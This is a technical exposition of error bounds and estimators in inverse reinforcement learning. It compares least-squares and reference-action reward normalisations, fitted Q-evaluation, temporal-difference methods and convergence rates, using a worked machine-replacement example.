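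Since π* is at most 1 and π̂ is at least α, x is at most log(1/α), so log(1/α) can replace max(x, 0). We then average over the expert's actions. The average of x is the KL divergence in that state, and the average of exp(−x) is the sum of π̂(a|s) over actions, which is 1 and cancels the −1. Averaging over states gives the lemma.

For small errors the mean squared log-ratio is close to 2K, so the lemma's bound is too large by a factor of only about [log(1/α) + 2]/2. Suppose the estimated probability of replacing a good machine is 0.08 instead of 0.10 and the estimate for a worn machine is exact. Then K is 0.00119 and the mean squared log-ratio is 0.00255. With a floor of α = 0.05, the lemma gives a bound of 0.0060.

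The floor α has to fall with the temperature λ. For action values that differ by at most Γ, the floor is again 1/(1 + (k − 1) exp(Γ/λ)), so as λ falls, 1/α grows exponentially in Γ/λ, while log(1/α) grows only roughly linearly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses a cruder conversion from KL divergence, with the factor 2/α, and warns that its error bound can be large for nearly deterministic experts. The table compares the two factors for two actions and Γ = 3.

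| Temperature λ | Floor α | log(1/α) + 2 | 2/α | λ² [log(1/α) + 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 5.0 | 42 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 8.0 | 809 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 14.0 | 326,000 | 0.9 |

Both papers measure the log-policy error under the expert's action frequencies, so the logarithmic factor could replace 2/α in the second paper's bound as well. The last column gives the factor in squared units of reward. This value falls as the temperature falls, so for a given K a nearly deterministic expert does not make the average error worse.

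The value of an individual rare action is harder to estimate when λ is small. For a good machine, the values of the two actions differ by 2.197. The expert takes the worse action with probability 0.1 at λ = 1, but with probability 0.00015 at λ = 0.25, so a thousand visits would usually contain no instance of it. We can then infer from the log that the action is much worse than the other, but not by how much.

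### Least squares does not enlarge the error

The least-squares reward is u − Πu, where Π is the projection on the shaping terms. The estimate applies the same projection to û. Subtracting one from the other gives

R̂ − R_LS = d − Πd.

The reward error is therefore the part of d that is orthogonal to the shaping terms, and by Pythagoras

‖R̂ − R_LS‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖Πd‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

Any part of the log-policy error that looks like a shaping term disappears, and the rest passes through at its original size. Combining this with the lemma and the KL bound from the first stage gives the other half of the theorem of Belomestny and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

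‖R̂ − R_LS‖² ≤ C λ² [ log(1/α) + 2 ] [ Δ + Bτ/N ],

where Δ is again the approximation error, Bτ/N the estimation error and C a numerical constant.

The bound contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is unusual for a problem with a long horizon. The factor does appear in the error in f, the function that produces the least-squares reward. This function changes by some h with Mh = −Πd, and since ‖Mh‖ is at least (1 − γ)‖h‖, h can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as d. The estimated value of each state may therefore be poor even when the estimated reward is accurate.

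The argument requires the true and estimated rewards to share one projection. That projection depends on the dynamics and on ρ*, which depends on the expert's true policy, so knowing the dynamics alone is not enough to compute it exactly. If the dynamics are estimated, the bound again includes powers of 1/(1 − γ).

The argument also requires measuring the error under ρ*, which gives little weight to states that the expert seldom visits. An error in those states could matter a great deal to someone who uses the reward to train an agent that visits them often. The guarantee does not apply to each entry separately, and for small errors in the machine owner's two probabilities, the projection can increase the largest single error by about 4 per cent.

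### A reference reward can enlarge it

When the analyst instead knows the average reward g(s) under a reference distribution μ, the second stage first computes

Q = (I − γPμ)⁻¹ (u − g)

and then R = Q − μQ + g. Here I leaves a function unchanged, and the inverse adds up discounted rewards along a run that follows μ after its first action. Replacing u with û and subtracting removes g:

R̂ − R = (I − μ)(I − γPμ)⁻¹ d.

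In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) write the reward in terms of the same operator. Under this formula, the expected error in R(s,a) is the sum of discounted log-policy errors along a run that takes action a in state s and then follows μ, minus the corresponding sum for a run that follows μ from the start.

This gives a bound in terms of the largest error. If no entry of d exceeds ε in size, each sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so the reward error is at most

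2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 times the largest log-policy error. It is exact if action a and the reference action lead to separate groups of states that the process never leaves, and the log-policy errors are ε in one group and −ε in the other.

Often the two runs soon meet, and from then on their errors cancel. For the machine, let μ always replace and g be zero. Both runs have a good machine from the third period onwards, so only the errors in the first two periods matter. Writing p and q for the probabilities of replacing a good and a worn machine, the rewards for keeping are

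- R(good, keep) = log(1 − p) − 1.45 log p + 0.45 log q
- R(worn, keep) = log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q − 0.9 log p.

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2.9 in the first line and 2 in the second, so for this machine the largest error can grow by a factor of at most 2.9, far below 20.

The signed coefficients in each line sum to zero, so an equal error in every log-probability would cancel. This holds for every μ and all dynamics, because a constant error contributes the same amount to both runs. An error that depends on the state generally does not cancel, because different actions lead to different states.

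A shortcut used by Tran and colleagues shows how much such an error can matter. To save computing time when estimating the rewards of many agents in one environment, they apply the operator to log-odds against a reference action instead of log-probabilities. The two differ by a function of the state alone. In the machine example, if μ always replaces, the shortcut would return the log-odds, which are 2.20 for keeping a good machine and 0.41 for keeping a worn one, instead of the correct rewards of 2.82 and 1.65. Tran and colleagues state that the gap need not vanish, but in their comparison the shortcut had little or no effect on reward recovery. The size of the effect depends on the environment and on μ.

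*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the average error instead of the largest one. Apart from errors in computing Q, its bound is

‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ √C₁ [ 1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ) ] ‖d‖,

where the norm follows the states and actions in the data. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to the expert's probability. C₂ is the product of C₁ and two ratios that compare distributions of states. One of them is large if following μ for a long time leads to states that are rare in the data. The other is large if the next states in the data are ones that a long run under μ seldom visits.

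The machine example does not meet the last condition. An owner who always replaces has a good machine in every period after the first, but about half of the next states in the log are worn. The ratio is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no bound, although the formula above shows the error is finite. If μ is the expert's policy and the data follow its stationary distribution, all the ratios equal 1 and the bound is ‖d‖/(1 − γ).

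### One wrong probability in the machine example

Suppose again that the analyst estimates the probability of replacing a good machine as 0.08 instead of 0.10, but knows the exact policy for a worn one. The table shows the resulting errors. Least squares uses the exact projection here.

| State and action | Log-policy error | Least squares | Replacing earns zero | Keeping earns zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
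| good, keep | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0 |
| good, replace | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.227 |
| worn, keep | 0 | 0.002 | 0.201 | 0 |
| worn, replace | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Root mean square under ρ* | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.252 | 0.052 |

If replacing earns zero, the estimated reward for keeping a worn machine rises by 0.20, from 1.65 to 1.85, although the analyst knew the owner's behaviour in that state exactly. The error enters through the value of a good machine, which the analyst infers under this normalisation from how reluctant the owner is to replace it. A lower probability of replacement implies that having to replace the machine loses 0.223 more in every period, so the estimated value of a good machine rises by 2.23 over the whole future. The estimated value of a worn machine rises by 0.9 times as much, or 2.01, because replacing it leads to a good machine one period later. Keeping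 a worn machine leaves it worn, so the next period's value cancels 0.9 of that increase, and the remaining tenth appears in the reward.

With keeping as the reference action, the same mistake causes an error of only 0.052. Keeping a good machine is common, so its log-probability is off by 0.022. Rare reference actions are risky because their log-probabilities are the least accurate and the calculation uses them again in every period. But an analyst must also know the reference action's reward, and so cannot choose the action for its frequency alone.

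Data on outcomes can reduce the error without changing the reward being estimated. If the analyst takes the exact average rewards in each state from the owner's accounts, as in the earlier example, and uses the estimated policy as μ, the root-mean-square error falls from 0.252 to 0.064. Under a policy close to the expert's, the log-policy errors nearly cancel within each state, because the probabilities sum to one and underestimating one action's probability means overestimating another's. This cancellation does not occur in a run that always replaces, because only the error for replacement enters in each state.

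The errors of 0.050 and 0.252 in the table are distances to different rewards, so they do not show that least squares recovers the owner's reward five times as accurately as the reference-action method. The first is the distance from the least-squares estimate to the least-squares reward, and the second is the distance from the reference-action estimate to the reward under which replacing earns zero. If replacing does earn zero, the least-squares estimate is 2.02 away from the true reward, and more data would not bring it closer. If replacing earns something else, 0.252 understates the error of the reference-action method, because it leaves out the error from assuming that replacing earns zero.

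The choice of normalisation again makes no difference to comparisons of maintenance rules. Under each estimated reward, starting from a worn machine, the gain from replacing the machine whenever it is worn rather than never replacing it is 1.12. The correct gain is 0.98. The fivefold difference in reward error is therefore entirely in a part of the reward that does not affect this comparison.

The same formulas give the sampling variance of an estimated reward. Suppose that the log contains 1,000 visits to each state and the analyst estimates both probabilities by their frequencies. When replacing earns zero, the reward for keeping a worn machine changes by −9 per unit change in p and by −1.92 per unit change in q. The frequencies have variances of 0.00009 and 0.00024, so

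variance of R̂(worn, keep) ≈ 81 × 0.00009 + 3.67 × 0.00024 = 0.0073 + 0.0009 = 0.0082.

The standard deviation of this reward estimate is 0.09, and about 89 per cent of the variance comes from the good state. Doubling the number of periods with a worn machine in the log would reduce the variance by 5 per cent, while doubling the number with a good machine would reduce it by 45 per cent.

With the projection held at its true value, the least-squares reward of the same pair has a standard deviation of 0.027, and almost all of the variance comes from the worn state.

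Tran and colleagues use the operator in a similar way to bound the error in a policy's value under the estimated reward. This error is a weighted sum of log-policy errors, with weights that depend on the states the policy visits and on the normalisation. For example, a policy that never replaces a worn machine receives R(worn, keep) in every period, so the error in its value is ten times the error in that reward, and nine tenths of any error in log p enters the reward. A bound that keeps these weights shows which probabilities the analyst most needs to estimate well, whereas the general factor 2/(1 − γ) does not.

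### Bounds for a set of rewards

Some published bounds on reward error look similar but are weaker. They guarantee only that for every reward that explains the expert, some reward that explains the estimated policy is close to it. This is easy to show for an expert with an entropy bonus and known dynamics, because replacing π* with π̂ in any compatible reward R_f, while keeping f fixed, changes the reward by exactly d, with no factor for the horizon. The extra error under a reference normalisation arises because the normalisation condition selects a different f when the policy changes.

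*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a deterministic expert without an entropy bonus. As in the work of Metelli and colleagues, the rewards that explain such an expert consist of shaping terms minus a non-negative penalty A(s,a) on actions the expert never takes. If the analyst keeps the shaping terms and penalties but replaces the expert's policy with the estimate, the reward changes only where the estimate allows an action the expert avoids. The penalty disappears there, so the error is A(s,a).

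This error depends on which actions have positive probability, so mistaking a probability of 0.10 for 0.08 would cause no error. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the penalty is at most R_max/(1 − γ). The horizon therefore affects Xu and colleagues' bound through the largest possible penalty, whereas under a reference normalisation it affects the bound through errors that accumulate along a run. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a finite-horizon bound of the same "some reward is close" form, which also allows for errors in the dynamics.

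Xu and colleagues go on to bound the error from N observed state-action pairs by

R_max/(1 − γ) × √( log(S·m/δ) / (2N) ),

where S is the number of states and m the number of policies that can be optimal at the chosen discount factor. This bound says little about how accuracy improves with data. Their estimated policy takes the most frequent recorded action in each state, and a deterministic expert's log contains no other action there. The estimate therefore never allows an action that the expert avoids, and the error that the formula bounds is zero for every N. The real difficulty with a short log lies in the states it does not contain and in choosing among the many rewards that fit.

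The paper's main conclusion is that a discount factor below the true one can produce a policy closer to the expert's when data are scarce. A lower discount factor limits the number of policies the method can fit, but it also makes the method plan less far ahead. In experiments on four simulated tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, the value that led the learned policy to choose the wrong action in the fewest states was below 0.99 for every amount of data.

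Lowering the discount factor is still not a good way to reduce error in the reward itself, because it shifts the estimate by more than it reduces the spread. If replacing the machine earns zero and each state is visited 1,000 times, using a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 lowers the standard deviation of the estimated reward for keeping a worn machine from 0.090 to 0.066. But the estimate is then centred on 1.10 instead of 1.65.

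## Estimating the reward when the dynamics are unknown

The Bellman step subtracts γ E[f(s′) | s,a], the discounted expected value at the next state. An analyst who does not know the dynamics cannot compute this expectation, and the log contains only one next state for each action the expert took.

In the machine example, having to estimate the dynamics adds little error. Keeping a good machine is the only action with a random outcome, and the analyst can estimate the probability of wear by counting how often a good machine wears when kept. A log of 1,000 periods contains about 424 periods in which a good machine is kept, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.024. If replacing earns zero, this uncertainty alone gives the estimated reward for keeping a good machine a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.22 from the errors in the two replacement probabilities.

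With continuous states, the analyst could instead estimate the whole distribution of the next state by smoothing. Kang notes, however, that the error of such an estimate falls only as N^(−c/d), where d is the number of state variables and c depends on how smooth the distribution is. The methods below estimate only the averages needed to compute the reward.

### Double sampling

Suppose the analyst knows the average reward g(s) under a reference distribution μ. The second stage then looks for the function Q that satisfies Q = û − g + γPμQ, where û is the estimated log-policy reward. It seems natural to choose the Q that makes the two sides as close as possible, with the recorded next state standing in for the expectation. But for any state and action,

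E[ (Q(s,a) − û(s,a) + g(s) − γ(μQ)(s′))² ] = (Q − û + g − γPμQ)²(s,a) + γ² Var[ (μQ)(s′) | s,a ].

This is the usual split of a mean square into a squared mean and a variance, and Kang proves the same identity for the soft Bellman equation. The variance depends on Q and does not shrink with more logged data. Minimising the left side therefore favours functions that give similar values to possible next states, whether or not those functions satisfy the Bellman equation.

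The bias can be large. For the machine, with replacement earning zero, the correct Q gives an average squared gap of 0.165, all of which is variance from keeping good machines. Another Q reduces the average to 0.051 by shrinking the difference in value between a good and a worn machine from 1.39 to 0.43. Even with unlimited data, the analyst would estimate rewards of 1.61 for keeping a good machine and 0.97 for keeping a worn one, instead of the correct 2.82 and 1.65.

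Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of the two gaps has the right expectation. The problem is therefore called double sampling. The second sample can come from a simulator but not from a log of continuous states. Kang favours a correction that removes the variance term and turns the minimisation into a minimax problem.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

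Another remedy is to compute the next state's value from an earlier estimate of Q and hold that value fixed during the fit. The variance term then does not depend on the fitted function, so it cannot affect the result. The fit is an ordinary regression, which estimates the conditional mean of its target.

Fitted Q-evaluation repeats this regression. Inside GenPQR, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the policy, and compute û from its logarithm.
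2. Start with Q₀ = 0.
3. In round k, compute a target for every recorded transition: y = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′), with the sum over next actions a′.
4. Regress y on s and a to obtain Qₖ, then return to step 3.
5. After K rounds, compute the reward as R̂ = Q_K − μQ_K + g.

Step 3 uses the recorded next state but averages over the next action, so the expert need not have followed μ. The regression can use a neural network, boosted trees or any other standard method.

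The table shows the rounds for the machine, with replacement as the reference action, an exact policy and unlimited data.

| Rounds | Q for replacing a good machine | Reward, keep good | Reward, keep worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.30 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −4.37 | 2.82 | 1.65 |
| 8 | −13.11 | 2.82 | 1.65 |
| no limit | −23.03 | 2.82 | 1.65 |

The estimated rewards are exact after two rounds, even though Q has by then covered less than a fifth of the distance to its limit. Stopping early omits the distant future, but here that omission changes every action's value by the same amount, so subtracting μQ cancels it.

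This may help explain why few rounds were enough in the GenPQR experiments. The neural-network version ran eight rounds with γ = 0.9, although 0.9⁸ is still 0.43. The boosted-tree version ran only four and recovered the reward much less accurately, so the gap between the two regression methods may partly reflect the number of rounds.

### The error bound for GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a bound for GenPQR with fitted Q-evaluation. For λ = 1 and with high probability,

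‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ √C₁ { √C₃ γᴷ e₀ + κ (ε + e_Q) + √(2/α) [1 + κ + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)] e_π },

where κ = 1 + γ√C₃/(1 − γ) and the norm follows the states and actions in the data.

The policy error e_π bounds the square root of the expected KL divergence from the first stage. This error changes the equation that Q should solve, and it can make the regression targets harder to fit, since û may be more irregular than the true log-policy. α is now a lower bound on both the expert's and the estimated probabilities. The factor √(2/α) comes from the cruder conversion of KL divergence discussed in the last section.

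One exact update, using the true log-policy, can take a function in the regression's function class outside that class. The approximation error ε is the largest resulting distance from the class, over all its members. A class with ε = 0 is called Bellman complete. The class needs to fit the results of the intermediate rounds as well as contain the correct Q. Enlarging it does not necessarily reduce ε, because each new member adds another update that the class has to fit.

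Estimates can diverge when the function class is incomplete, even if it contains the true value. In an example from Kang, state 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, γ is 0.99, and 99 per cent of the data come from state 1. The analyst approximates the value by θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Kang shows that a gradient method diverges in this example. Repeated regression also diverges, because each round multiplies θ by 1.94 and any nonzero starting value grows without limit.

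The sampling error e_Q is the amount by which each regression's error exceeds that of the best fit in the class. For a class with d_F effective parameters, it is typically of order √(d_F/N), up to logarithmic factors. If the analyst uses a separate part of the log for each round, N/K replaces N in this rate.

The iteration error γᴷe₀ is what remains of e₀, the largest error in the starting guess. With γ = 0.9, the factor γᴷ falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds. The bound doesn't account for the cancellation in the table above, so it can greatly overestimate the number of rounds needed to estimate the reward.

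If K grows with the logarithm of N and the policy class has d_U effective parameters, the bound is of order

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ ε + √(d_F/N) + √(d_U/(αN)) ],

again up to logarithmic factors. Both statistical errors then fall at the usual rate of 1/√N, while ε stays.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ measure coverage. C₁ and C₂ are the ratios from the last section. C₁ compares μ with the expert's policy, and C₂ also compares the states in the data with those that a long run under μ visits. C₃ compares the frequency of each state-action pair after any number of steps under μ, starting from the data, with its frequency in the data.

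For the machine, with μ always replacing, C₂ is again infinite, but C₃ is 21.25, because μ replaces a good machine in every period after two steps, while the log shows this in 4.7 per cent of periods. The proof uses C₂ only to bound the error in Q that comes from the policy error. This error in Q is a discounted sum of log-policy errors along a run under μ, so C₃ could replace C₂ there. The theorem would then cover the machine, though its guarantee would be weak, because the factor √C₁ κ that multiplies a regression error would be about 134.

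Geng and colleagues proved a related bound for DeepPQR, but only for one neural-network architecture. They also required the function class to be exactly complete and the policy estimate to be accurate in every state, which is hard to guarantee because maximum likelihood controls only an average error. GenPQR's bound requires the policy estimate to be accurate only on average, allows ε > 0, applies to any function class and has explicit coverage conditions. These weaker assumptions do not show that GenPQR has a faster rate.

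### Temporal-difference estimation

If Q is a weighted sum of known basis functions, the analyst can solve for the limit of the repeated regressions directly. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this idea to avoid estimating the dynamics. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and for each feature z they estimate its expected discounted sum under the expert's policy. Writing the sum as φ(s,a)ᵀω, with φ a vector of basis functions, they choose ω so that

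E[ φ(s,a) { z(s,a) + γ φ(s′,a′)ᵀω − φ(s,a)ᵀω } ] = 0,

where a′ is the expert's next recorded action. The solution is

ω = E[ φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′))ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ φ(s,a) z(s,a) ].

The expression in braces is the temporal-difference error. The condition multiplies it by φ instead of squaring it, so the next state appears only once in each product, and averaging over the logged data estimates every term without a variance bias. Replacing z with û − g gives the Q that GenPQR needs when μ is the expert's own policy.

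Following the expert's own next action also matters for stability. Adusumilli and Eckardt's recursion does this, and they show that the matrix in its solution is invertible whenever γ < 1 and the basis functions are not redundant. Kang describes their approach using a chain that always takes the reference action instead. The data then no longer match the policy being evaluated, so the method can diverge as in the two-state example. Kang's warning therefore applies to the reference-action version, not to the original recursion.

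A poor basis still causes error. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, note that the error of a temporal-difference solution can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the basis allows, which is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Instead of using a basis, they keep a separate value for every state and action and update it along simulated paths. In tests on a machine-replacement model and a model of food purchases, their method was up to three or four orders of magnitude more accurate than standard forward simulation, with paths up to ten times shorter. But unlike Adusumilli and Eckardt's method, it requires an estimate of the dynamics to simulate the paths.

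With continuous states, errors in the estimated choice probabilities also affect the final estimates directly. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction term that removes this effect to first order, and they estimate the probabilities on one part of the data and use them on another.

### Renewing actions

Sometimes the analyst needs no recursion at all. An action is renewing if the distribution of the next state does not depend on the present state, as with replacement of the machine. When the reference action a° is renewing, the equation for the expert's value from the reference-action method,

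V*(s) = g(s) − λ log π*(a°|s) + γ E[V*(s′) | a°],

has the same last term in every state. The choice probabilities and g therefore determine V* up to a constant. Let

ℓ(s) = λ log π*(a°|s) − g(s).

Substituting V* into the Bellman equation and eliminating the constant gives

R(s,a) = g(s) + λ log[π*(a|s)/π*(a°|s)] + γ { E[ℓ(s′) | s,a] − E[ℓ(s′) | a°] }.

The formula compares taking a now and a° in the next period with taking a° in both. After that the two plans have the same future. For a worn machine, keeping it earns

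0.405 + 0.9 × (log 0.4 − log 0.1) = 1.65,

as before. This is also why two rounds of fitted Q-evaluation were enough.

Estimating the formula takes one regression, of ℓ(s′) on s and a, and one average over the periods that follow the reference action. The regression target contains no unknown value function, which avoids the double-sampling problem and the risk of divergence. Errors also do not accumulate over the horizon. If the dynamics are exact and every log-policy error is at most e in absolute value, the reward error is at most 2(1 + γ)e. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 3.8e, compared with 20e for the general bound.

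Renewal helps in this way only if the reference action is the one that renews. If the reference action, which earns zero, is keeping the machine, the formula does not apply, because a kept machine's future depends on its present state. Renewal is a special case of finite dependence, the property that different initial actions can lead to the same distribution of states after a few periods. Arcidiacono and Miller used this property in 2011 to speed up the estimation of discrete choice models. Adusumilli and Eckardt report that their method is about as fast as such shortcuts where finite dependence holds, and substantially faster than the alternatives where it does not.

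### A computable least-squares estimator

Computing the least-squares reward means projecting û onto the shaping terms f(s) − γE[f(s′) | s,a]. Both the shaping terms and the projection weights depend on unknown distributions. Minimising the average square of û(s,a) + f(s) − γf(s′) over the logged transitions would again add a variance term and so select a different reward. Belomestny and colleagues construct an estimator that avoids this for states in a d-dimensional cube.

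The analyst first replaces the transition operator P, which maps f to its expected value at the next state, with a finite matrix. To do this, they choose p basis functions of the state, such as polynomials or splines, and make a copy of them for each action. The approximate operator projects f onto the state functions, takes the expected value at the next state, and projects the result onto the functions of state and action. This is a Galerkin approximation, a standard technique for solving differential equations numerically. Its error is of order p^(−β/d), where β measures the smoothness of the transition density and d is the dimension of the state. If β = 1, doubling p halves the error when the state has one dimension, but reduces it by only about 7 per cent when the state has ten.

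The smoothness condition excludes deterministic transitions between continuous states because these transitions have no density. The simulated environment in the GenPQR experiments has such transitions, so this theory would not cover it.

A finite basis does not remove the double-sampling problem. The equations for the p coefficients of f, written θ, contain products of two expected next-state values for the same state and action. Belomestny and colleagues remove the products by treating three intermediate results as additional unknowns:

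- u contains the coefficients of the expected next value of f.
- z contains the coefficients of the expert's average, in each state, of γ times that expected value minus û.
- v contains the coefficients of the resulting reward.

For example, the equation for u is Gu = Xθ, where G is the average of ψ(s,a)ψ(s,a)ᵀ, X is the average of ψ(s,a)φ(s′)ᵀ, φ is the vector of state functions and ψ is the vector of state-action functions. The next state appears once in X and not in G, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of both. A final equation requires the reward to be orthogonal to the shaping terms in the basis. With k actions there are 2p(1 + k) unknowns, or 12 for the machine with one basis function per state.

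The estimator separates the reward into its average in each state and each action's deviation from that average. The analyst must therefore centre the basis functions and û in these equations by subtracting their means over actions under the expert's policy. Belomestny and colleagues compute these means with π̂, which introduces another error from the first stage.

They then solve the system by two-timescale stochastic approximation. After each transition, the algorithm moves every unknown a small step in the direction that reduces the current error in its equation. The steps for u, z and v are larger than those for θ, so these intermediate results can track the slowly changing f. At the nth transition, the step size is proportional to n^(−a) for u, z and v and to n^(−b) for θ, with 1/2 < a < b < 1.

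In the theorem, a = 1 − 1/log N and b = 1 − 1/(2 log N), so the ratio of the fast step to the slow step grows by a factor of at most about 1.65 over the run. The separation therefore comes mainly from starting with a much smaller step for θ, which the theorem also requires.

The updates use a second trajectory of N periods, independent of the one that produced π̂, so the proof can treat π̂ as fixed. An analyst with a single long trajectory would have to split it, and the two parts would be only approximately independent.

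### The four-part bound

Theorem 5.8 of Belomestny and colleagues bounds the root-mean-square distance from the output to the least-squares reward by the sum of four errors, up to numerical constants. E stands for √Δ + √(Bτ/N), where Δ is the approximation error of the policy class and Bτ/N is the first-stage estimation error.

| Source of error | Size | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| estimated policy | λ √(log(1/α) + 2) · E | policy class, mixing time, log length |
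| finite basis | λ log(1/α) · L p^(−β/d) / (1 − γ) | smoothness and dimension of the dynamics |
| centring with π̂ | λ log(1/α) · C_p (E + E²) / (1 − γ)⁴ | first-stage error, basis, discount factor |
| stochastic updates | C′_p log³(4/δ) / √N | mixing time, basis, discount factor |

The constant L measures how strongly the transition density varies, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The policy error is the same as with known dynamics, and the other three errors come from not knowing them. In the centring error, (1 − γ)⁻⁴ is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99.

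The constant C_p is worse. It equals b_p¹⁶ divided by the fourth powers of the smallest eigenvalues of two matrices of averages, where b_p is the greatest length of the vector of basis functions in any state. For an orthonormal basis, the mean squared length of this vector is p, so b_p is at least √p and b_p¹⁶ is at least p⁸. C_p also grows when the expert rarely takes some action, because one of the eigenvalues becomes small. For the machine, C_p is about 4.2 million, even though two basis functions represent its dynamics exactly.

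More basis functions reduce the approximation error but increase the centring error. Suppose that β/d = 1/2, that C_p grows as p⁸, and that the policy class has a fixed number of parameters and contains the expert's policy. Ignoring the other constants and logarithmic factors, the best p balances p^(−1/2) against p⁸/√N. This gives p = N^(1/17) and guarantees an error of order N^(−1/34). Halving the guaranteed error would take 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times as much data. With a million periods, p would be about 2. The calculation also ignores C′_p, and the theorem does not specify how C′_p grows with p.

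This rate comes from an upper bound on the error, so the estimator may converge faster. The 16th power comes from multiplying bounds on several matrices, and some of these bounds are loose. For an orthonormal basis, for example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the matrix X has norm at most 1, whereas bounding it by the lengths of its two vectors gives a bound of order p. A sharper proof could probably lower the exponent considerably. If p basis functions added only the sampling noise of an ordinary regression, about √(p/N), the same balance would give a rate of N^(−1/4). Belomestny and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how much data the estimator needs in practice.

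## How fast any estimator can learn the reward

The log limits how fast the reward can be learned, even when the analyst knows the dynamics. With finitely many states, the squared error can fall as 1/N because the policy consists of a fixed number of probabilities. With continuous states, the policy consists of functions, and the rate depends on their smoothness and number of variables. Here, Belomestny and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the two-stage least-squares estimator and a lower bound that holds for every estimator of a closely related reward. Both bounds fall at the same rate in N, up to logarithmic factors.

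### Smooth action values

The state is now a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For the machine, it could be the mileage alone (d = 1), or the mileage, age, load and running temperature (d = 4). There are k actions, and each action's soft value Q*(s,a) has Hölder smoothness β. If β = 1, the values at any two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. If β = 2, the same is true of the function's slope, so the function has no kinks. Larger values of β restrict higher derivatives in the same way. The smoothness radius W bounds the function, its derivatives and these rates of change.

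The policy depends only on differences between action values within a state, so the assumption that action values are smooth needs to hold for only one compatible reward. The log-policy reward has action values λ log π*(a|s), so a smooth log-policy is sufficient.

The theorem also assumes that the values of any two actions in the same state differ by at most Γ, which keeps the expert's action probabilities bounded away from zero.

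### The upper bound

The analyst fits the policy with a separate sparse ReLU network for each action. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and a network is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed how such networks can approximate any smooth function. The construction divides the cube into small cubes and approximates the function's Taylor polynomial on each.

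If the small cubes have side r, the polynomials have an error of order Wrᵝ. Keeping the error in every action value to at most e requires r to be about (e/W)^(1/β), and so about (W/e)^(d/β) cubes. The number of non-zero weights grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

An error of e in the action values changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most 2e²/λ². This is the approximation error Δ in the KL bound from the first stage. The estimation error in that bound is proportional to the number of weights, so the total is of order

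e²/λ² + k (W/e)^(d/β) τ/N,

where τ is the mixing time. Larger networks reduce the first term and increase the second. The best choice makes the two equal, which gives

e² = W^(2d/(2β+d)) · (λ² k τ/N)^(2β/(2β+d)).

The squared reward error is at most of order λ² times the KL divergence, so it is also at most of order e². Theorem 4.8 of Belomestny and colleagues gives this bound, apart from a power of log N and a smaller term for the confidence level. The squared error thus falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), the classical rate for estimating a smooth function from noisy measurements.

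This rate depends on the limit Γ on differences in value. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, study networks that estimate class probabilities, the same task as the first stage. They assume that the probabilities are smooth but allow them to approach zero. An error of 1/M in the probabilities can then cause a KL divergence of order 1/M, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/M². The same balancing then gives a rate of only N^(−β/(β+d)). With β = 2 and d = 4, for example, the KL divergence would fall as N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2). The faster rate returns if sufficiently few states have small probabilities.

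*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) quotes this slower rate from earlier work and favours training classifiers with the hinge loss instead. The hinge loss would not help here, because it targets only the most likely action.

### What the rate means for sample size

Halving the root-mean-square error takes 2^(2+d/β) times as much data. The table shows this factor.

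| Number of state variables | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4,096 | 128 |

With 20 state variables and β = 2, an analyst who has a million periods of data would need about four billion to halve the error. If the policy had a fixed number of parameters, four times as much data would be enough. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding 1/n rate for rewards that are linear in known features.

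Additional structure can remove most of this slowdown. Suppose the log-odds of replacing the machine are a sum of separate effects of mileage, age, load and temperature. The networks then only have to approximate functions of one variable, and the factor for β = 2 is 5.7 however many variables there are. Schmidt-Hieber proves this for regression, along with similar results for other functions built from simpler ones. The same argument, which counts network weights, also applies to the policy. The estimator must be able to exploit the structure, however. Schmidt-Hieber shows that wavelet series, an older smoothing method, can still converge at the slow d-dimensional rate when the function depends only on the sum of the variables.

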